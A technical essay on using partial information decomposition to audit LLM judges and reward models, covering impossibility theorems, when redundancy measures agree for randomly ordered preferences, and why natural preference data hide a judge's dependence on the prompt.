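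These labels form a hierarchy called the redundancy lattice. One label, β, is below another, α, if every group in α contains some group in β. The redundancy at a label is the sum of its own part and all the parts below it, so an auditor with a redundancy measure can work upward from the bottom:

Part(α) = Red(α) − Σ Part(β), summed over all labels β below α.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of parts as a Dedekind number (from a fast-growing sequence in combinatorics) minus two, which is 4 for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. There are only 2ⁿ − 1 equations for n sources, one for each mutual information between a set of sources and the verdict. This leaves one number undetermined for two sources, 11 for three and 151 for four. There are also fewer measures to choose from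 with more than two sources, because BROJA, the dependency-constraint measure and the do-calculus measure give a full decomposition only for two.

The mixed parts in the third row of the table have no counterpart with two sources. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) describes such a part as information that one source supplies alone and the other two supply only jointly. For example, suppose a judge fails every response in French and passes every response in English. Half of the prompts are in French and half are in English. Independently of the prompt's language, half of the rubrics require an answer in that language and half require an answer in the other, and every response complies. The response alone then determines the verdict, and so do the prompt and rubric together, but neither the prompt nor the rubric alone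 carries any information about it. If no part is negative, the equations put the whole bit in the mixed part for "response, or prompt with rubric".

An auditor who left out the rubric would count this bit as unique to the response. In general, the response's unique part in a two-source audit is the sum of three parts in the audit that adds the rubric: information the response shares with the rubric alone, information it shares with the rubric and prompt only jointly, and information that only the response supplies. "Unique to the response" therefore means unique among the inputs the auditor included.

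### Three bits that do not fit into two

With three or more sources, five reasonable requirements turn out to be incompatible:

- Symmetry: the order of the sources makes no difference.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.
- Invariance under relabelling: renaming the target's values changes none of the parts.
- Non-negative parts: no part is below zero.
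- Independent identity: two independent sources have no redundancy about a target that copies both.

Rauh and colleagues proved an early version of this result from stronger assumptions. Matthias and colleagues showed that the identity requirement is needed only for independent sources and that monotonicity is unnecessary. They also pointed out that the original proof relied on an unstated assumption about relabelling.

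The counterexample is a hypothetical Grader C with three inputs: a prompt that asks for a long or a short answer, a response that is long or short, and a note from an automatic checker that records whether the two match. The requested length and the actual length are independent, and each is equally likely to be long or short. The note is their exclusive-or. Grader C copies all three facts into its report. Any two of them determine the third, so there are four possible reports, all equally likely, and the report has 2 bits of entropy.

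Any two of the three inputs are independent of each other. For example, the note is equally likely to record a match whether the prompt asks for a long or a short answer. Under independent identity, two independent inputs have no redundancy about a copy of themselves. Grader C's report is a copy of any two inputs with its four values renamed, because the third fact follows from the other two. Every pair therefore has zero redundancy about the report, by relabelling.

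But each input carries 1 bit about the report, which makes 3 bits, and the three together carry only 2. In the difference

I(S₁;V) + I(S₂;V) + I(S₃;V) − I(S₁,S₂,S₃;V) = 3 − 2 = 1,

information that exactly one input supplies by itself cancels. Information that two inputs each supply remains once, and information that all three supply remains twice. Information that no single input supplies enters with a minus sign. If no part is negative, the difference can be 1 only if some pair of inputs has positive redundancy, which contradicts the previous step.

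Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, interpret the example as breaking the rule that the parts add up to the whole. Each fact in the report is available from its own input or from the other two inputs together. This suggests three mixed parts of 1 bit each, which add up to 3 bits, while the whole is only 2 bits.

In the 2026 paper, Lyu and colleagues go further and attribute the problem to the lattice itself. They construct two systems whose targets both consist of three bits, each available from one source or from the other two together. In one system the three bits are independent, so the total information is 3 bits. In the other, the third bit is the exclusive-or of the first two, so the total is 2 bits. Both systems have the same three mixed parts of 1 bit each, so no formula can recover the total from the parts.

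This argument assumes that one should assign the parts by checking, for each bit of the target separately, which inputs reveal it. Minimum specific information doesn't do this. Its parts add up to the total for any number of sources, so it must assign different parts to the two systems. I think the result is a strong objection to the intuitive reading of the labels, but it does not rule out every measure on the lattice.

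### Two scores and the order of conditioning

Several scores cause trouble even with two inputs. Mutual information obeys a chain rule: the information about a pair of scores is the information about one score plus the information about the other once the first is known. The corresponding rule for redundancy would be

Red(V₁,V₂) = Red(V₁) + Red(V₂|V₁),

where the last term is the average redundancy among items with the same first score.

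Liardi et al. and Matthias et al. independently proved that no measure can obey this rule and also satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms of symmetry, self-redundancy and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source determines one already included. The axioms imply that a source with no information about the target has no redundancy with any other source, and that two sources which each determine the target are fully redundant. The proof also assumes that the order of the two scores doesn't matter.

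A crude judge of helpfulness and safety can serve as the counterexample. Half of the requests are risky, and half of the responses are refusals, independently of whether the request is risky. The safety score is low for risky requests and high for harmless ones, regardless of the response. The helpfulness score is high when the response refuses a risky request or answers a harmless one, and low otherwise.

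If we consider safety first, the redundancy is 0 because the response carries no information about the safety score. Among items with the same safety score, the request's risk is constant, so it carries no information about helpfulness and the redundancy is again 0. The two redundancies sum to 0 bits.

If we start with helpfulness, the redundancy about that score is 0, because the score depends only on how the two inputs match and neither input alone carries information about it. Among items with a high helpfulness score, every risky request has a refusal and every harmless one has an answer, so either input alone determines the safety score. Among items with a low helpfulness score, the pairing is reversed, and either input still determines the safety score. The redundancy about safety given helpfulness is therefore 1 bit, and the two redundancies sum to 1 bit.

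Liardi and colleagues explain that conditioning on one part of the target can create or destroy information that the sources share. Mutual information avoids this problem because it involves only one source at a time. For this judge, the prompt and the response each carry 1 bit about the two scores, whichever score is taken first.

The redundancy for a joint helpfulness-and-safety score therefore does not always equal the sum of the redundancies for each score. In this example, the two scores together are a relabelled two-bit copy, so BROJA gives 0 bits of redundancy for the joint score and minimum specific information gives 1 bit.

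Decomposing the scores jointly can also hide how one of them depends on the inputs. Under BROJA, the helpfulness score alone has 1 bit of synergy, but the pair of scores has 1 unique bit from each input and no synergy. This is because the safety score reveals whether the request was risky, and the response is then enough to predict the helpfulness score. An auditor who decomposed only the pair might conclude that this judge never checks whether the response fits the prompt, even though its helpfulness score depends only on that. It is safer to decompose each score separately and not add up the results.

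### What an auditor can give up

Both theorems concern measures meant to work for every distribution, so an auditor who wants a general method has to give up at least one of the requirements. Matthias and colleagues note that a measure could still meet the requirements for a narrower class of systems, and that the discrete counterexamples leave open whether a measure for continuous variables alone could meet them.

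One option is to accept negative parts. This resolves the conflict for three sources, but the parts are then no longer shares of a total, and the auditor has to explain what a negative amount means. Allowing negative parts also doesn't guarantee the chain rule. The common change in surprisal measure allows them and still violates the rule. The shared exclusions measure obeys it, but only by assigning redundancy to sources that carry no information. For the helpfulness-and-safety judge, shared exclusions gives a total redundancy of 0.415 + 0 = 0.415 bits if safety comes first and −0.585 + 1 = 0.415 bits if helpfulness comes first. The first order includes 0.415 bits of redundancy about the safety score, even though the response is completely irrelevant to that score.

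Another option is to let the decomposition depend on the scores' names or order. Matthias and colleagues construct one that handles the scores in the order listed and adds up the results. It has no negative parts and obeys the chain rule. When they base it on minimum specific information, the example judge has two unique bits if safety comes first, but one redundant and one synergistic bit if helpfulness comes first. Reordering the scores would change the audit's conclusion, so this seems to me the worst option unless the scores have a meaningful order.

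An auditor could also give up independent identity by using minimum specific information, whose parts are never negative for any number of sources. However, this measure cannot distinguish Grader A from Grader B.

Kolchinsky defines redundancy and synergy separately and drops the inclusion-exclusion principle, which for two sources would let an auditor calculate either from the other. The results are never negative, for any number of sources. For Grader C, redundancy and synergy are 0 and each input has 1 unique bit, so the parts sum to 3 bits, although the total is only 2. Matthias and colleagues object that information in one source is either also in the other or not, so redundant and unique information must add up to deserve their names. An auditor can still use Kolchinsky's quantities as separate measurements, but not as percentages of the verdict.

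A single synergy figure avoids most of these choices. Kolchinsky's synergy works for any number of inputs and equals BROJA's for two. Lyu and colleagues offer an alternative that is easier to compute:

H(V|S₁′,…,Sₙ′) − H(V|S₁,…,Sₙ).

The do-calculus measure uses a stand-in for one input, while this measure uses one for every input, S₁′ to Sₙ′. With two inputs, its value equals the do-calculus measure's synergy, so it can also be negative. Either value measures how much of the verdict depends on combining inputs, but not which inputs matter.

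Coarser summaries need no new definition of redundancy. The redundancy-synergy index is the sum of the separate informations minus the total, as computed for Grader C. O-information similarly indicates whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a set of variables, without treating one of them as the target. With only a prompt, a response and a verdict, O-information equals co-information, so redundancy and synergy can cancel. The redundancy-synergy index is also zero for the judge that fails French responses, even though that judge has a full bit in a mixed part.

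The last option is to merge the inputs into two groups. BROJA meets all five requirements for two sources, so the first theorem no longer applies, although the chain rule still fails if there are several scores. However, the result depends on the grouping. For the judge that fails French responses, the verdict's 1 bit is redundant between the groups if the prompt and rubric form one group and the response the other. If the rubric and response are grouped instead, the same bit is unique to their group. Merging also hides synergy within a group, so if the prompt and rubric are merged, a judge that checks only whether the prompt suits the rubric would appear to use information unique to that group.

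An auditor who wants to know whether a verdict depends only on the response can usually accept this loss. The auditor can treat the prompt, rubric, system prompt and any reference answer as one source and the response pair as the other, and run a separate decomposition for each score.

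## When the definitions agree about a preference between two responses

For the AND judge, the choice of definition can change the redundancy by 0.311 bits. The choice matters much less when the verdict is a preference between two responses. If the auditor shows the responses in random order, the prompt alone carries no information about whether the first or the second will win. Under most definitions, a source that carries no information by itself has no redundancy with any other source, so the remaining parts are ordinary mutual informations.

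### Why the prompt alone cannot predict the winner

Suppose a judge compares responses a and b to prompt x. Let p(x,a,b) be the probability that it answers "first" when a comes first. The auditor runs the comparison in both orders and averages the probability that a wins:

q(x,a,b) = ½[p(x,a,b) + 1 − p(x,b,a)].

The formula includes the last two terms because a comes second in the reversed order, so a wins whenever the judge does not answer "first". Swapping a and b in the formula gives q(x,b,a) = 1 − q(x,a,b).

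Next, a fair coin, independent of the prompt and of the responses, decides which response counts as first, and the auditor draws the verdict V with the averaged probability. For a given prompt and two given responses, the probability of "first" is then

½ q(x,a,b) + ½ q(x,b,a) = ½.

The same holds for every pair of responses, so it also holds on average over the pairs for any given prompt. "First" therefore wins half the time whatever the prompt is, so V is independent of X and I(X;V) = 0.

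A reward model doesn't need the averaging step, because it scores each response separately and σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1, so its probabilities already have the required symmetry. The auditor still needs to randomize the order of the responses. Mao and colleagues, for example, put the preferred response before the rejected one in each training item. Suppose an auditor keeps this order, and a reward model agrees with the human choice on 95% of coding prompts but only 60% of creative writing prompts. If half of the prompts are of each kind, the kind of prompt carries 0.14 bits about whether the model prefers the first response. Shuffling the responses removes this information.

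### From no information to no redundancy

The proof needs three properties. By self-redundancy, the redundancy of the prompt taken as the only source is I(X;V), which is 0. By monotonicity, adding the response pair as a second source cannot increase that figure. If redundancy also can't be negative, it must be exactly 0, and the basic equations give the rest:

Unq(X) = I(X;V) − Red = 0

Unq(Y) = I(Y;V) − Red = I(Y;V)

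Syn = I(X;V|Y) − Unq(X) = I(X;V|Y).

Williams and Beer showed that the third property follows from the other two. Adding a constant as a third source cannot increase the redundancy. The prompt and the response pair each determine the constant, so by monotonicity the redundancy of all three sources equals that of the constant alone, which is 0. The redundancy of the original two is therefore at least 0.

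The verdict has exactly 1 bit of entropy here, which allows a more explicit formula. Let h(p) be the entropy of a two-way verdict with probability p, q(x,y) the probability of "first" for a prompt and an ordered pair, and q̄(y) the average of that probability over the prompts that go with the pair. Then

Unq(Y) = 1 − E[h(q̄(Y))]

Syn = E[h(q̄(Y))] − E[h(q(X,Y))].

The remaining E[h(q(X,Y))] is noise, and the three quantities add up to 1 bit. Synergy is the uncertainty added by averaging over prompts, so it is zero if each pair's probability is the same for every prompt that goes with it. Mao and colleagues also use the average q̄, to define what they call a reward model's prompt-free preference label.

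### Which measures agree

Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare, all satisfy self-redundancy, 16 have non-negative redundancy and 14 are monotonic. The 14 monotonic measures satisfy all three properties. One of them, an unpublished measure based on an auxiliary variable, is monotonic only for two sources, which is enough for an audit of a prompt and a response pair. The 14 also include minimum specific information, BROJA, the common-variable measure, the Blackwell-order measure and the dependency-constraint measure. These five give three different redundancy values for the AND judge, but they must agree about a preference when the order of the two responses is randomised.

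The proof's assumptions are stronger than necessary. It needs only the property that Matthias and colleagues call "No Information, No Redundancy", under which a source that is independent of the target has no redundancy with any other source. Ince's common change in surprisal has this property even though it is not monotonic and can produce negative parts. It counts an overlap only if both sources change the probability of the verdict in the same direction, and a prompt that is independent of the verdict never changes that probability.

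The formulas for two more measures give the same answer for preferences. The do-calculus measure replaces the prompt with a stand-in that is connected to the responses only through the verdict. If the prompt is independent of the verdict, the stand-in is independent of the responses, and the redundancy I(X′;Y) is 0. James and colleagues also examined a measure that uses the highest-entropy distribution that preserves the observed relationship between each source and the verdict. In that distribution the two sources are independent of each other once the verdict is known, so the same reasoning applies. With these two, 17 of the 19 measures agree.

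The two exceptions are the specificity-and-ambiguity measure and the shared-exclusions measure. They give different results for the prompt-following judge, whose verdict is an exclusive-or. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) reports one bit of redundant specificity and one bit of redundant ambiguity for the exclusive-or. These cancel and leave one bit of synergy, the same result as most of the definitions. The shared-exclusions measure gives −0.585 bits of redundancy, and so 0.585 unique bits for each source.

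Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, attribute the negative value to misinformation, meaning that learning only that the prompt or the response pair has its observed value makes the true verdict seem less likely. The redundancy is an informative component of 0.415 bits minus a misinformative component of 1 bit. Each component is monotonic and non-negative, but their difference need not be either.

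The average can be negative even though a person who kept receiving such statements could learn to bet against them. Makkeh and colleagues explain this by imagining a channel that sends true "or" statements in which one half may be false. For the exclusive-or, there are twelve equally likely combinations of a case and a true statement, and the receiver's best guess is right in eight. The four failures are exactly the combinations in which both halves are true. The redundancy averages over only these four, which the receiver can't distinguish from the rest.

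The negative number has a coherent meaning, but it makes the other parts easy to misread. Someone who has only the prompt can do no better than guess, even though 0.585 bits are labeled "unique to the prompt." That value arises because the prompt's unique and redundant parts must add up to I(X;V), which is 0. An auditor who wants to know what someone could predict from each text should use one of the 17 measures that agree.

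### A judge that follows length half the time

For the length judge and the prompt-following judge, all the information about the verdict falls into a single part of the decomposition. A more realistic judge mixes the two behaviors. With probability one half it prefers the longer response regardless of the prompt, and otherwise it follows the prompt. As before, half of the prompts ask for a long answer, and the longer response is equally likely to come first or second.

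| Prompt asks for | Longer response comes | Probability of "first" |
|---|---|---|
| long answer | first | 1 |
| long answer | second | 0 |
| short answer | first | ½ |
| short answer | second | ½ |

For either kind of prompt, the verdict is "first" half the time, so I(X;V) is 0. Someone who knows only that the longer response comes first expects "first" with probability ¾. That leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so the response-unique part is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Someone who also knows the prompt is certain of the verdict in half the cases and must guess in the other half, which leaves 0.5 bits. The synergy is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and the two parts add up to 0.5 bits.

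The parts do not estimate how often a judge applies each rule. This judge applies each rule half the time, yet its parts are unequal, and they differ from what each rule would contribute separately. A judge that followed length half the time and tossed a coin otherwise would have 0.189 bits of response-unique information and no synergy. One that followed the prompt half the time and tossed a coin otherwise would have 0.189 bits of synergy and nothing else. These sum to 0.378 bits, less than the mixed judge's 0.5, because the two rules agree whenever the prompt asks for a long answer, which makes the mixed judge's verdict certain in those cases.

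A reward model can behave almost like this without switching between rules. Suppose it gives a response 3 points for being the longer one and 3 points for having the requested length. When the prompt asks for a long answer, the longer response leads by 6 points and wins 99.8% of the time under the Bradley-Terry rule. When the prompt asks for a short answer, each response gets 3 points and wins half the time. The response-unique part is 0.187 bits and the synergy is 0.301 bits.

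### The same judge with different prompts

The prompt-following judge had 1 bit of synergy and no response-unique information when half of the prompts asked for long answers. Suppose 90% of them do, and the same judge still follows every prompt. I(X;V) is still 0, because the order of the responses is random for both kinds of prompt. But someone who knows only which response is longer can predict the verdict 90% of the time by always picking the longer one. This leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, so the response-unique information rises to 0.531 bits and the synergy falls to 0.469 bits.

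If a fraction s of the prompts ask for long answers, the response-unique part for this judge is 1 − h(s) and the synergy is h(s). At s = 0.99, these are 0.919 and 0.081 bits, so an auditor might conclude that the judge bases its choices almost entirely on length, even though it takes every prompt into account. The parts depend on both the judge and the distribution of prompts, so an audit report should state where the prompts came from and compare two judges only on the same prompts.

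The response-unique part alone can't identify the cause. A judge that ignores the prompt and picks the longer response 90% of the time also has 0.531 bits of response-unique information, but its other 0.469 bits are noise and its synergy is 0. Changing the mix of prompts would not change this judge's parts. More generally, as long as every prompt remains possible with every response pair, reweighting the prompts can change the amount of synergy but cannot create or eliminate it.

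The following table gives the parts, in bits, for all four judges. The last two columns show the redundancy under the two measures that disagree with the others.

| Judge | Response-unique (17 measures) | Synergy (17 measures) | Redundancy, specificity and ambiguity | Redundancy, shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Prompt-following | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.585 |
| Mixed | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.439 | −0.042 |
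| Prompt-following, 90% long | 0.531 | 0.469 | −0.232 | −0.316 |

A redundancy of R bits makes the prompt-unique part −R, reduces the response-unique part by R and increases the synergy by R. The specificity-and-ambiguity measure therefore agrees with the majority on the exclusive-or but differs most from it on the length judge. That judge never uses the prompt, yet the measure gives it 1 bit of redundancy, −1 bit of prompt-unique information and 1 bit of synergy. For an audit of prompt dependence, finding synergy in a judge that ignores the prompt seems a stronger reason to avoid the measure than its negative parts.

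### Ties, reward gaps and absolute scores

The result applies only to a verdict with two outcomes. Many language-model judges can also declare a tie, and the prompt can make ties more or less likely. If half of the prompts are translation requests, and a judge declares a tie on all of those and on no others, the prompt alone provides 1 bit of information about the verdict. The auditor can restore the symmetry by assigning each tie at random to one of the two responses, but the decomposition then doesn't show how often the judge declares a tie.

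The reward gap has a similar problem, because its size can still depend on the prompt even though random order makes positive and negative gaps equally likely for every prompt. Suppose a reward model separates responses by 3 points on coding prompts and by 1 point on all others, and half of the prompts are about coding. The prompt then carries no information about the gap's sign but 1 bit about its value. An auditor who decomposes the numerical gap instead of the preference can't rely on the agreement result.

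Absolute scores don't have this symmetry. Consider a reward model that gives a response 1 point for having the requested length and another 2 points if the prompt is about coding. Half of the prompts are about coding, half ask for long answers, and half of the responses are long, all independently. The score is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so it has 2 bits of entropy. The prompt alone provides 1 bit of information about the score, because it determines whether the response gets the 2 points. The response's length alone provides none. The proof also works with the sources exchanged, so the redundancy is 0 and the score contains 1 bit unique to the prompt and 1 bit of synergy.

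If the same reward model compares a long response with a short one, the coding bonus cancels, and the verdict has 1 bit of synergy and no prompt-unique information.

Real responses usually reveal the topic, since an answer to a coding question tends to contain code. The bonus is then predictable from either text, so this model has the same structure as Grader A, and the definitions disagree about its redundancy. Someone auditing absolute scores therefore generally has to choose a definition.

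Bradley-Terry training also gives a reason to distrust the prompt-unique part of a reward model's scores. The training depends only on the reward gap, so the example model would fit the same preference data equally well without the coding bonus, but its scores would then have no prompt-unique information. The bonus must therefore come from something other than the comparisons, such as the starting weights or an extra term in the loss. An auditor can remove the bonus by subtracting the average reward of a fixed number of responses to the same prompt. But the spread of the centred scores may still depend on the prompt, so I(X;V) may not be 0.

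### Position bias that depends on the prompt

Random order without averaging is enough only if a judge's position bias is the same for every prompt. Suppose a language-model judge answers "first" 60% of the time on every kind of prompt. The verdict then has slightly less than 1 bit of entropy, but the prompt still doesn't help predict it, and the 17 measures still agree.

For example, suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and a judge picks the longer response on easy prompts but always answers "first" on hard ones. It answers "second" only if the prompt is easy and the longer response comes second, so it is equivalent to the AND judge, with "second" corresponding to a pass. Each source carries 0.311 bits of information about the answer, and the definitions disagree in all the ways they do for the AND judge.

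The definitions agree again after averaging over both orders. On hard prompts, each response wins in one of the two orders, so its average probability of winning is one half. On easy prompts, the longer response still wins every time. These probabilities are the same as the mixed judge's, with "easy" in place of "asks for a long answer", so the response-unique part is 0.189 bits and the synergy is 0.311 bits.

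Yet this judge uses the prompt only to decide whether length counts, not to check whether a response does what the prompt asked. Synergy in a preference shows that the prompt changes a response's probability of winning, which can happen because the judge rewards responses that fit the prompt or because it chooses at random on some prompts. An auditor can distinguish these cases by comparing q for the same pair under different prompts. If the judge follows requests for length, changing the request from long to short should move q across one half. For the judge that chooses at random on hard prompts, q moves to one half but never crosses it.

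Running every comparison twice doubles the compute, and an auditor may have only one order for each item. In that case, I(X;V) still bounds how far the measures can disagree. For all 14 monotonic measures, the redundancy lies between 0 and I(X;V), so no part can differ between two of them by more than I(X;V). If a judge answers "first" on 60% of the prompts in one half and 50% in the other, the bound is 0.007 bits. If the rates are 70% and 30%, it is 0.119 bits. When the order is random and the verdict has two outcomes, I(X;V) can be nonzero only if position bias varies with the prompt, so it also measures that variation.

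## Why ordinary preference data hides what depends on the prompt

If an auditor randomises the order of the responses, the synergy under most definitions is I(X;V|Y), the information the prompt adds for someone who already knows the response pair. Estimating it requires verdicts on the same response pair under different prompts. The toy judges saw every combination of prompt and response pair, but in ordinary preference data each pair appears only with its own prompt. On such data the estimate is close to zero for every judge, even one that bases each verdict on the prompt, however many verdicts the auditor collects.

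### A limit that does not depend on the judge

Conditional mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;V|Y) is also the drop in uncertainty about the prompt when someone who knows the responses learns the verdict:

I(X;V|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,V).

The last term cannot be negative, so

Unq(X) + Syn = I(X;V|Y) ≤ H(X|Y).

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains after reading both responses. It does not depend on the judge. If the responses reveal the prompt, then also reading the prompt cannot help anyone predict the verdict.

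A dataset might have 1,000 prompts, half asking for long answers and half for short ones. Each prompt has its own two responses, in random order, and no text occurs twice. The full text of a response pair therefore identifies its prompt, so H(X|Y) is 0. The pair is then enough to work out the prompt-following judge's verdict, so I(Y;V) is 1 bit, and the whole bit counts as unique to the response pair. The length judge, which never reads the prompt, gets the same decomposition.

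The prompt-following judge had 1 bit of synergy earlier because Y recorded only which response was longer, which does not reveal the request. An auditor could likewise describe each pair here by a few features instead of its full text. This raises H(X|Y), but it can also attribute to the prompt something the judge read in the responses. Suppose the pairs average 500 words for requests for long answers and 50 words for requests for short ones. A "mimic" judge ignores the prompt and picks the longer response if the pair averages more than 200 words, and the shorter one otherwise. It agrees with the prompt-following judge on all 1,000 items. If Y is the position of the longer response, both judges have 1 bit of synergy, and if Y is the full text, both have none. Because the two judges produce identical data, no calculation on these data can distinguish them. They disagree only on new combinations,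 such as a request for a short answer paired with two essays averaging 500 words.

### How well responses identify their prompts

One reason H(X|Y) can be zero in a dataset is sampling. Mao and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible responses than any dataset can contain, so different items typically have different response pairs. If every pair occurs only once, the estimate of H(X|Y) is zero, even if one of the pairs is "Yes" and "No", which could answer thousands of questions.

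The other reason is that many responses reveal what someone asked. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) builds a scoring method on this. A small language model reads only the response and guesses the instruction, and the score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. On a set of questions that tests whether responses stay on topic, the method picked the best of four responses 59.6% of the time, averaged over 13 small models, compared with 25% by chance. The paper leaves out one-word answers and refusals, which are the cases where H(X|Y) stays large.

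On a set that tests precise instructions, the average was only 23.3%. The subject of a prompt seems easier to recover than its detailed requirements. This is little help to an auditor with natural data, because telling 1,000 prompts apart takes only about 10 bits, and the subject usually provides that much information. H(X|Y) becomes substantial only when the data contain several prompts on the same subject that ask for different things.

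A little uncertainty about the prompt doesn't change much. Suppose a pair's own prompt has a probability of 99%, and the other 1% is spread over prompts, half of which ask for the opposite length. Someone who knows the pair can then predict the prompt-following judge's verdict with 99.5% accuracy, and the synergy is 0.045 bits.

### Scoring each pair under several prompts

An auditor can fix this by keeping each response pair, changing the prompt and running the judge again. This needs no new human labels, since the target is the judge's own verdict. With k equally likely prompts for each pair, H(X|Y) is log₂ k bits, so two prompts are enough to allow one bit of synergy. If the auditor shows each of the 1,000 pairs once with a long request and once with a short one, synergy is 1 bit for the prompt-following judge and zero for the length judge and the mimic. Using only a few prompts per pair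 introduces estimation error when verdicts are noisy.

The harder decision is which prompts to use, because the result describes the judge only under the combinations the auditor chose.

The simplest choice is to draw prompts at random from the dataset, regardless of the response pair. The resulting figure then applies to a distribution in which prompts and responses are independent, with joint probability p(x)p(y). H(X|Y) therefore equals H(X), its largest possible value for that mix of prompts. When Mao and colleagues tried such swaps on a real reward model, the reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

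But most of these combinations make no sense, such as two pasta recipes in reply to a question about tax. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) objects that methods that mix features freely evaluate a model on inputs unlike its training data. The problem is severe for some judges. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and the implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model. Mao and colleagues found this value too unstable on mismatched texts to decompose.

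Even a sensible judge can look insensitive to the prompt. One example is a judge that always picks the better response for the pair's own prompt and picks at random when both responses are off topic. If it judges each pair under the pair's own prompt and nine unrelated ones, the better response wins 55% of the time on average. The synergy is 0.093 bits, the response-unique part is 0.007 bits, and the remaining 0.9 bits are noise. The synergy is low because only one of the ten prompts gives the judge a reason to prefer either response. An auditor who uses random prompts should therefore report the noise too.

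**Prompts weighted by plausibility.** Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses. For independently generated responses, Bayes' rule gives

P(x|y₁,y₂) = P(x) P(y₁|x) P(y₂|x) / Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y₁|x′) P(y₂|x′).

Mismatched combinations then have almost no influence. The weights in effect reconstruct the natural distribution, which a finite dataset samples too thinly, so "Yes" and "No" are paired with the many prompts they could have answered. This fixes the sampling problem, but where responses truly identify their prompt, the correct weight on that prompt is close to 1 and the limit on synergy is as low as before.

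The weights quickly reach this extreme when responses are long. If each word of a 300-word response is only 5% less likely under another prompt, the whole response is about 5 million times less likely. Small errors in the word probabilities accumulate in the same way, so the weights are hard to estimate well. To calculate the weights, an auditor also needs access to the model that wrote the responses.

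For other datasets, Mao and colleagues use a fixed substitute, which gives weight p to the original prompt and (1 − p)/(K − 1) to each of the other K − 1 prompts. The choice of p can determine the result. If half of the other prompts ask for the opposite length, the prompt-following judge has 0.811 bits of synergy at p = 0.5, 0.286 bits at p = 0.9 and none at p = 1. Mao and colleagues interpret p = 1 as a pessimistic assumption that treats the whole preference as independent of the prompt. That caution suits their purpose of choosing training examples, but in an audit it would rule out the prompt dependence that the audit is meant to measure.

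**Small edits can reverse the correct verdict.** An auditor can also keep the subject and change only what the prompt asks for. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) generated more than 20,000 examples in which two contexts reverse the preference between the same two responses. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza trade. An added sentence states which of these matters. If the two contexts are equally likely, the uncertainty about the prompt given the responses, H(X|Y), is 1 bit, which is the most information a two-way verdict can carry.

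Their results also show that the measured effect of context depends heavily on the dataset. The reward model UltraRM agreed with the labels 52.3% of the time without the added sentence and 87.6% with it. On an older dataset, where the context rarely changes which response is better, its agreement rose only from 88.8% to 91.0%. An auditor with only the older data might have concluded that UltraRM barely uses context.

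*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) extended the idea to 1,097 sets of four responses. Each set has four prompts, each favouring a different response, and two paraphrases of every prompt. Within each pair of responses, each one is favoured equally often, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would be right half the time. The best of the 24 models tested was right in 69.97% of comparisons. If a is the share of pairs that a model gets right under both prompts and b is the share it gets wrong under both, its accuracy is (1 + a − b)/2. For the best model, a − b is about 0.40, so it switched its preference correctly on at least about 40% of the pairs.

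The paraphrases are useful for a different reason. A judge that changes its verdict because of a harmless rewording also has synergy. If S is the style a prompt asks for and W is its wording, the chain rule separates the two effects:

I(X;V|Y) = I(S;V|Y) + I(W;V|S,Y).

A good judge should have as little as possible of the second term.

Edits like these reveal dependence only on the features of the prompt that someone thought to edit. Zhou and Li vary formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, so a judge could follow all of their prompts without checking whether a response is on topic. Mao and colleagues made a narrower set for training, in which an added sentence asks for the longest or shortest possible response. The examples from Pitis and colleagues are synthetic, mostly in English and limited to single exchanges.

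The edit also has to reverse the correct verdict; otherwise, an unchanged preference doesn't show that the evaluator ignored the edit. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which researchers keep the prompt and both candidate responses fixed but swap the preference labels in examples of a user's earlier choices. They keep a variant only if the dataset's explicit rules confirm that the right answer has changed. This check makes a reversed verdict easier to interpret, but limits the test to preferences that can be written as rules.

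### Observing and intervening

In causal terms, natural data are observational because they record which prompts and responses occur together, while crossed data are interventional because someone sets the combinations. The judge sees only the prompt and the responses, so the probability of a verdict given both, P(v|x,y), is the same in either case. Only p(x,y), the weight on each combination, changes. Natural data therefore give P(v|x,y) only for the combinations that occur.

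The credit each source gets depends heavily on the weights given to different prompt-response pairs. For example, a judge might read only the response and fail it if it is in French. In natural data, the prompt and response share a language, so the prompt also predicts the verdict and the information is redundant. If the auditor assigns prompts regardless of language, the prompt predicts nothing about the verdict, and all the information is unique to the response.

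Researchers who attribute a model's output to its input features have long argued over the same choice. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational version of their attribution method still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. The interventional version gave it none.

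In information theory, the interventional counterpart of mutual information is called effective information. It is the mutual information between inputs and output when someone sets the inputs at random, with every value equally likely. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, split it into parts. Since the intervention makes the inputs independent, they set redundancy to zero, take each input's own effective information as its unique part, and count the remainder as synergy:

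Syn = EI(X,Y→V) − EI(X→V) − EI(Y→V).

An exclusive-or yields 1 bit of synergy. Yang and colleagues say that independence implies zero redundancy, but this is true only under some definitions of redundancy. For the AND judge, their formula agrees with the common-variable measure, while BROJA finds redundancy even though the inputs are independent. The measures agree when the judgment is a preference between randomly ordered responses.

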